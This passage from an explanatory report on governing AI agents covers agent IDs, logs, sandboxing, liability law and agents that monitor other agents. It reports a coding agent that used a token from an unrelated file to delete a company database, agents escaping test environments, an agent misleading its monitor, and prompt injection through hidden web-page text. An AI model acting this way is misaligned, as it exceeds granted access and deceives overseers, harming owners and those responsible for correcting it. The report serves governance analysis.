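Asking for a person's approval is another common control, but it becomes less effective the more often it is used. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Hackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks about everything may therefore be supervised less effectively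 than one that asks only before it spends money.

### Visibility and agent IDs

People cannot stop or correct an agent if they do not know what it is doing or whose it is. Visibility measures are meant to provide this information. Developers can test an agent before release, deployers can see its inputs and outputs, and the companies whose tools it uses can see its requests. But agents act so quickly that one can take many consequential steps before anybody looks.

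An agent ID is a unique identifier that lets others see that they are dealing with an agent and whose agent it is. IAPS suggests it could also record the agent's function, its behaviour in tests and any incidents it has been involved in. In the report's example, a freelance writer called Sarah gets a persuasive email from a possible client. An icon shows that the sender is an agent, "WriteAssist-v2.3-Prospector", which produces marketing content. Sarah looks up its developer and concludes that the message is automated outreach.

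If the textbook-buying agent had such an ID, the company that runs it would first register the agent and issue its credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to facts that others can verify, such as a digital signature of the agent's current code and model. If someone tampered with the code, the signature would no longer match.

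The company would then link the agent to the buyer and give it a token, a digital permit, to spend up to $30 in the next hour. Anyone who steals a simple "bearer" token can use it, like cash. Newer methods also make the agent prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. When the agent placed the order, the bookseller would check its credentials and the limits on its authority. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends repeating this check at every critical operation. If the agent misbehaved, the company could revoke its identity, and the records would show which agent had acted.

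This would establish which agent placed the order and on whose authority, but not whether the buyer wanted that particular book or whether a hidden instruction on a web page had hijacked the agent. In an account of government guidance on agents, Enterprise Security Tech says that a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit logs. The guidance therefore recommends giving every agent narrow privileges as well as a distinct identity.

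In Sarah's case, a scammer could also leave out the icon, and the email would look as if a person had sent it. A missing ID is suspicious only if honest agents always show one and people have some way to prove that they are people. Requiring that proof could take away much of people's anonymity online.

### How far agent IDs had got by late 2026

In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would start with the easier half of the problem, agents that help staff, handle security or write software inside an organisation, and would produce a practical guide. It would not at first cover outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that wrote to Sarah.

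The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. In the meantime, NIST has published blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST wrote in its August post that many people give agents their own passwords. Websites then have trouble telling the agent from its user, and records of the agent's actions point to the wrong party. Work on credentials for consumers' agents was still at an early stage.

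The US government has a similar gap in its own systems. According to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, federal agencies have no unified system for establishing agents' identities (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Companies are moving faster. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, for example, combines controls on a running agent's identity, authority and access with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, 2026). But an ID is of little use to a bookseller that cannot check it, so separate commercial schemes will need common standards to work across the internet.

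At the end of 2025, few agents identified themselves reliably. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a site could verify where they came from. Six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. The developer of Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

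Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone is like a human assistant and need not obey the rules that websites set for automated crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A site that can recognise agents can also block them, perhaps to protect its own business. This gives developers a commercial reason to hide even harmless agents, which voluntary IDs are unlikely to overcome.

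The index also has no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. For 23 agents, it has none on third-party testing. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had published and did not test the agents, so an empty entry does not mean a safeguard is missing. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

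### Activity logs and privacy

An ID identifies an agent, and an activity log records the agent's inputs and outputs, including its exchanges with users, tools and other agents. Investigators can use these logs to trace an accident to its cause. IAPS suggests keeping more detailed logs where the risk is higher.

The more useful a log is, the more it threatens privacy. The companion agents in "Agent-Driven Renaissance" listen to elderly people's memories and remind them to take their medication. A full log would help explain a missed dose, but it would also hold someone's medical history and family secrets, and a thief could steal all of it. A deployer could log only actions, such as "reminder sent at 9:00", and not conversations. That would be enough to detect a missed reminder, but not to detect that the agent had talked its user out of taking the pill.

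### Security and robustness

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. In 2025 security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet could treat such text as commands, as Staufer and colleagues recount. Agents also run longer than chatbots, so they are more likely to meet conditions their training did not cover.

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking an agent to find such weaknesses before someone else does. Rapid response deals with the attacks that testing misses. After seeing a few successful attacks, the developer trains a filter on them to block similar ones. This doesn't protect the first victims, and it works only if somebody notices the attacks, which is one reason security depends on visibility.

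Sandboxing limits the damage an agent can do by running it in an isolated environment and checking whatever goes in or out. Developers documented it for only nine of the 30 agents in the index. The 2026 tests in which models entered real companies' systems showed that a sandbox also has to be set up correctly. NIST adds that even an agent with tight permissions may find a forgotten password or a software flaw and use it to gain more access.

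Access control determines who may give an agent instructions. IAPS gives the example of "Zer0", an agent that finds zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. At first only vetted experts from certified organisations may use it, to protect critical infrastructure. After a fixed period for developing and installing patches, a wider group of security researchers gets access under strict agreements. Later the public gets a limited version for educational purposes.

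Anthropic tried something similar a year after the report came out. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By November it had made this division lasting, with two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

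The Zer0 example assumes that patches will be ready when the waiting period ends, but two months may be too short. After an agent finds a flaw, someone has to check the report, write a repair and get users to install it, so the number of people available for this work may matter more than the length of the waiting period. A company could instead wait until the software's makers had fixed most of the critical flaws, but then the length of the wait would depend on the slowest of them, and competitors might not wait.

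### Where a policymaker could start

The taxonomy is useful as a checklist. A government that had funded only alignment research could use it to see what it had neglected. IAPS acknowledges that one measure can serve several purposes. An agent ID, for instance, counts as a visibility measure, but it becomes a control measure when a trading platform turns away agents without one. Sandboxing is listed under security, although it also restricts the agent. IAPS also acknowledges that visibility and control can conflict with privacy and security.

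This overlap matters because the categories are not in order of priority, and some of the measures depend on others. Police who want to shut down a criminal agent have to know which agent it is and who runs it, and a bank can reverse an agent's payments only if it can tell them apart from the customer's own. These dependencies are an argument for starting with IDs and basic logs, at least where agents handle money or sensitive systems.

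The three layers are more helpful for deciding whom to approach. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few developers could improve the model layer for most of the market. The system layer is spread across more companies. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform, for example, HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model, so a rule for only one of them would leave gaps. At the ecosystem layer, websites, banks and agent developers have to agree on standards, which is slow and gives governments the clearest reason to step in.

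In 2025, IAPS described most of its examples of these measures as largely untested. By late 2026, companies routinely used stop buttons, approval requests and restricted tools, and some used sandboxes and staged access. Signed requests existed but were rare. A general system for undoing agents' actions across many companies and an ID that any website could check were still mostly ideas.

Even when a measure is in use, outsiders often cannot tell how well it works. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may not be enough and that governments may need to require it. Such a requirement would be a fairly easy first step, since a developer that has already tested its agent would only have to publish the results. It would also give developers that have not tested their agents a reason to start.

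## Law, access to agents and the questions the report leaves open

A sandbox can limit the damage an agent does, and a log can help investigators trace it, but neither determines who should pay for it. IAPS gives this as its main reason for thinking technical measures will not be enough. Companies may also take less care if they do not expect to be held responsible for what their agents do. Even safe agents would not necessarily make everyone better off, since a few owners could still collect most of the income they produced.

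The fifth category of measures, societal integration, is meant to fill these gaps. IAPS gives four examples: commitment devices, schemes for equal access, agents that follow the law, and liability rules.

### Promises, access and obedience to the law

A commitment device lets an agent make a promise that others can rely on. Suppose the agent buying a textbook finds a copy for $28 from a seller's agent it has never dealt with. Whichever side goes first, by paying or by shipping, risks being cheated. With escrow, a third party holds the $28 and releases it when the carrier confirms delivery. A smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically, could do this instead. Neither device can verify that the parcel contains the right book, so they work best when a computer can check that each side has done its part.

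Schemes for equal access would guarantee many people, perhaps everyone, the use of agents or of services that agents provide, such as tutoring. If agents do much of an economy's valuable work, a person who has one can produce more, so wider access may make wealth less concentrated. IAPS also mentions a universal basic income funded by AI companies' profits. Access alone might not equalise much, because a large company running a million agents would still do far more work than a person with one. The guide leaves open which arrangement would be best and who should run it.

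A law-following agent would put the law above its user's instructions. IAPS worries that developers will otherwise build agents that are loyal only to their users and treat laws as obstacles. If the cheapest copy of the textbook were clearly stolen, a law-following agent would refuse to buy it even if the user insisted. Legislatures as well as AI companies would then set limits on what agents do. But an agent can do harm without breaking any law. Laws also differ between countries and are often vague, so somebody would have to decide which laws an agent follows and how it interprets them.

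### AdGent's mistake

The guide illustrates liability rules with an imaginary agent called AdGent, which creates online advertisements and decides where to place them. A marketing firm uses it to promote a financial company's new product. AdGent aims for engagement and ignores the client's reputation, so it places the advertisements on websites with extremist content. The public is outraged, and an investigation finds that the marketing firm gave suitable guidelines and the financial company approved only the general strategy, but the developer had not tested AdGent properly. The developer is mainly responsible and has to compensate the financial company.

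In the story, the flaw is unforeseen, but the developer is still at fault for not finding it. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it. Here, a reasonable developer probably would have, because extremist pages can attract a lot of engagement. The question is harder if an agent does harm in a way nobody had imagined. IAPS acknowledges that the law's reliance on foreseeability may not suit agents that act against the intentions of both user and developer.

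Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that juries may treat unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a company would struggle to argue that an agent leaving its test environment was unforeseeable. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Under negligence, a developer who took reasonable care would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss.

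Causation is also hard to prove. AdGent would make thousands of small choices about wording and websites, each affected by its design, its instructions and the results of earlier choices. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the chain of events, and an analysis for the California Legislature says that AI's autonomy strains this part of the law. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long the chain can be. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Even with complete logs, it could be hard to tell which message or training decision caused the attack.

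A court may also have to divide the blame. Suppose the financial company lost $1 million, and the court found the developer 70% at fault, the marketing firm 20% and the financial company itself 10%. Under a comparative fault rule, the financial company could recover at most $900,000. The developer would owe $700,000, or more in places where one defendant can be made to cover another's share. This problem doesn't arise in the guide's example, because the marketing firm's conduct is blameless.

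Real cases are more complicated. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's main database. Anthropic had made the model, Cursor had made the tool, and PocketOS had a powerful token where the agent could find it.

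### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The law of agency already governs people who act for others. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines this law with the economics of delegation to identify four problems with AI agents. If a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, the agent may know things about its methods that the user does not (information asymmetry). It also has to judge which methods the user would permit (authority), whether it is serving the user's interests (loyalty), and whether it may hand work to other agents (delegation).

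Employers deal with such problems by offering incentives, monitoring staff and enforcing rules. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. An agent has no salary to lose, and IAPS points out that the threat of a lawsuit does not inherently deter it. Liability therefore has to influence the people and companies behind the agent.

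The case for making developers pay is that they can often prevent a fault most cheaply. If a test for extremist placements cost AdGent's developer $100,000, and 500 marketing firms would otherwise spend $2,000 each on their own checks, testing once would save $900,000. The firms probably could not inspect or retrain the model anyway. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compares AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would blame the manufacturer.

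The case for making deployers pay is that they choose the agent's task, tools and permissions. A developer cannot know whether a customer will use its agent to draft birthday cards or connect it to a bank account. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might withdraw useful products or restrict them heavily. Victims can also identify the deployer more easily. A sensible division would hold developers responsible for defects they could have found and deployers for the access and instructions they gave, although both kinds of fault can contribute to one accident, as in the PocketOS case.

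Courts have so far mostly dealt with what AI says. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). The Air Canada ruling also concerned false information. Google and Air Canada had presented the AI's words to the public as part of their own services, which makes these cases easier than a dispute over an agent's actions on someone else's system. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described the question as "wide open" in June 2026.

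### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it now covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, write that courts may presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove. This would help someone harmed by an agent that had made thousands of decisions.

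Most national drafts keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was released, so a manufacturer could still avoid liability when its agent behaves unexpectedly. Finland excludes it. Only three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished writing the directive into national law by September.

The directive would not help AdGent's client, a financial company. It makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The client would need a claim under its contract or national law, which the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves available. A contract may offer little protection, as ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses of its AI agent.

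The EU AI Act has no separate framework for agents, so the obligations that apply to an agent depend largely on what it does. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Stricter duties for high-risk uses, including risk management and human oversight, will not apply until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens wanted the rules back, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. Van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development. Such rules could matter for incidents like those of summer 2026, because a model under test may not yet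 be on the market, so product liability may not apply.

The clearest US statute is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not settle whether the developer or the deployer is liable, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. AdGent's developer, for example, could still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the flaw.

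Several federal proposals go further. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. A second bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, concerns hacking by agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The law professor Paul Ohm had told a Senate hearing that existing law is hard to apply to computer crimes that no human intended.

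### What governments ask of deployers

Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, consider it the only formal framework made specifically for agents. The framework says there is no consensus on what an agent is, but its criterion is some independent planning and action over several steps. This is a lower bar than the IAPS definition, under which an agent needs little or no instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance also published guidance in 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

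The Australian report on multi-agent systems is more practical than the IAPS guide for a company that already wants to use agents. Reid and colleagues say that every agent should have an identifiable party responsible for its actions, its safeguards and the business process it carries out. IAPS leaves most of this to liability rules, which usually matter only after something has gone wrong. Reid and colleagues also advise companies to consider whether a simpler, less autonomous system would do the job, and to give any sub-agent no more authority than the agent that created it.

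A small design choice can prevent an expensive mistake. In one example, a contractor on a short-term job asks the company's chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the empty fields would have prompted the booking agent to ask.

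Reid and colleagues do not prescribe particular controls or recommend policies, but they list the IAPS guide as "reputable guidance" on governing single agents, alongside the Singapore framework, the Five Eyes guidance and a list of security risks from the nonprofit OWASP. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has also cited the guide. These citations show that people who work on official guidance know of the guide, but they are not evidence that it changed any government's requirements.

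### The six open questions

IAPS ends with six questions, and researchers and governments have made very uneven progress on them.

| Question | What has changed since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| How can people evaluate agents' performance and risks over time? | METR now tests agents on much longer tasks. Reid and colleagues warn that testing agents one at a time misses behaviour that arises between them. |
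| Which technical, legal and policy measures should society use? | Stop buttons and restricted tools are common. Reid and colleagues match controls to particular failures but leave the choice to deployers. |
| How can the benefits be shared fairly? | There has been little visible progress. The liability laws and bills deal with compensation for harm, not access to agents. |
| What are the systemic political and economic risks? | Studies disagree about AI's effect on young people's jobs, and there is less evidence about political power. |
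| How do laws need to change? | California has barred the "autonomous AI" defence, and the EU has extended product liability to software. |
| What part should agents play in governance? | Companies use AI to monitor agents, but its failures have made the risks clearer. |

The question of fair sharing has probably received the least attention relative to the importance the guide gives it. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published in June would make online services more accessible to agents, require agents to act in their users' best interest and create a federal registry of trusted agents. The bill could make the market more competitive, but it would not provide agents to people who cannot afford them.

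### Agents that monitor other agents

IAPS suggests that trusted agents could work as monitors, mediators and enforcers. Their main advantage would be speed. If 1,000 agents each take ten actions a minute and a person can review two a minute, checking everything would require 5,000 people. A monitoring agent that passed on only the most suspicious 1% would reduce that to 50. It could also pause a dangerous action before a person could review it.

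But monitors can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same actions, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Reid and colleagues also warn that language models tend to agree with one another when they should check independently. They cite a study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

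An agent might also mislead its monitor, as would have happened with one of Anthropic's monitors in the Mythos 5 attack. Monitors are safer if they use a different model from the agent's, check actions against outside evidence and cannot approve payments or expand permissions. Deployers would still need people to investigate serious alerts, and somebody would have to answer for the monitor's mistakes.
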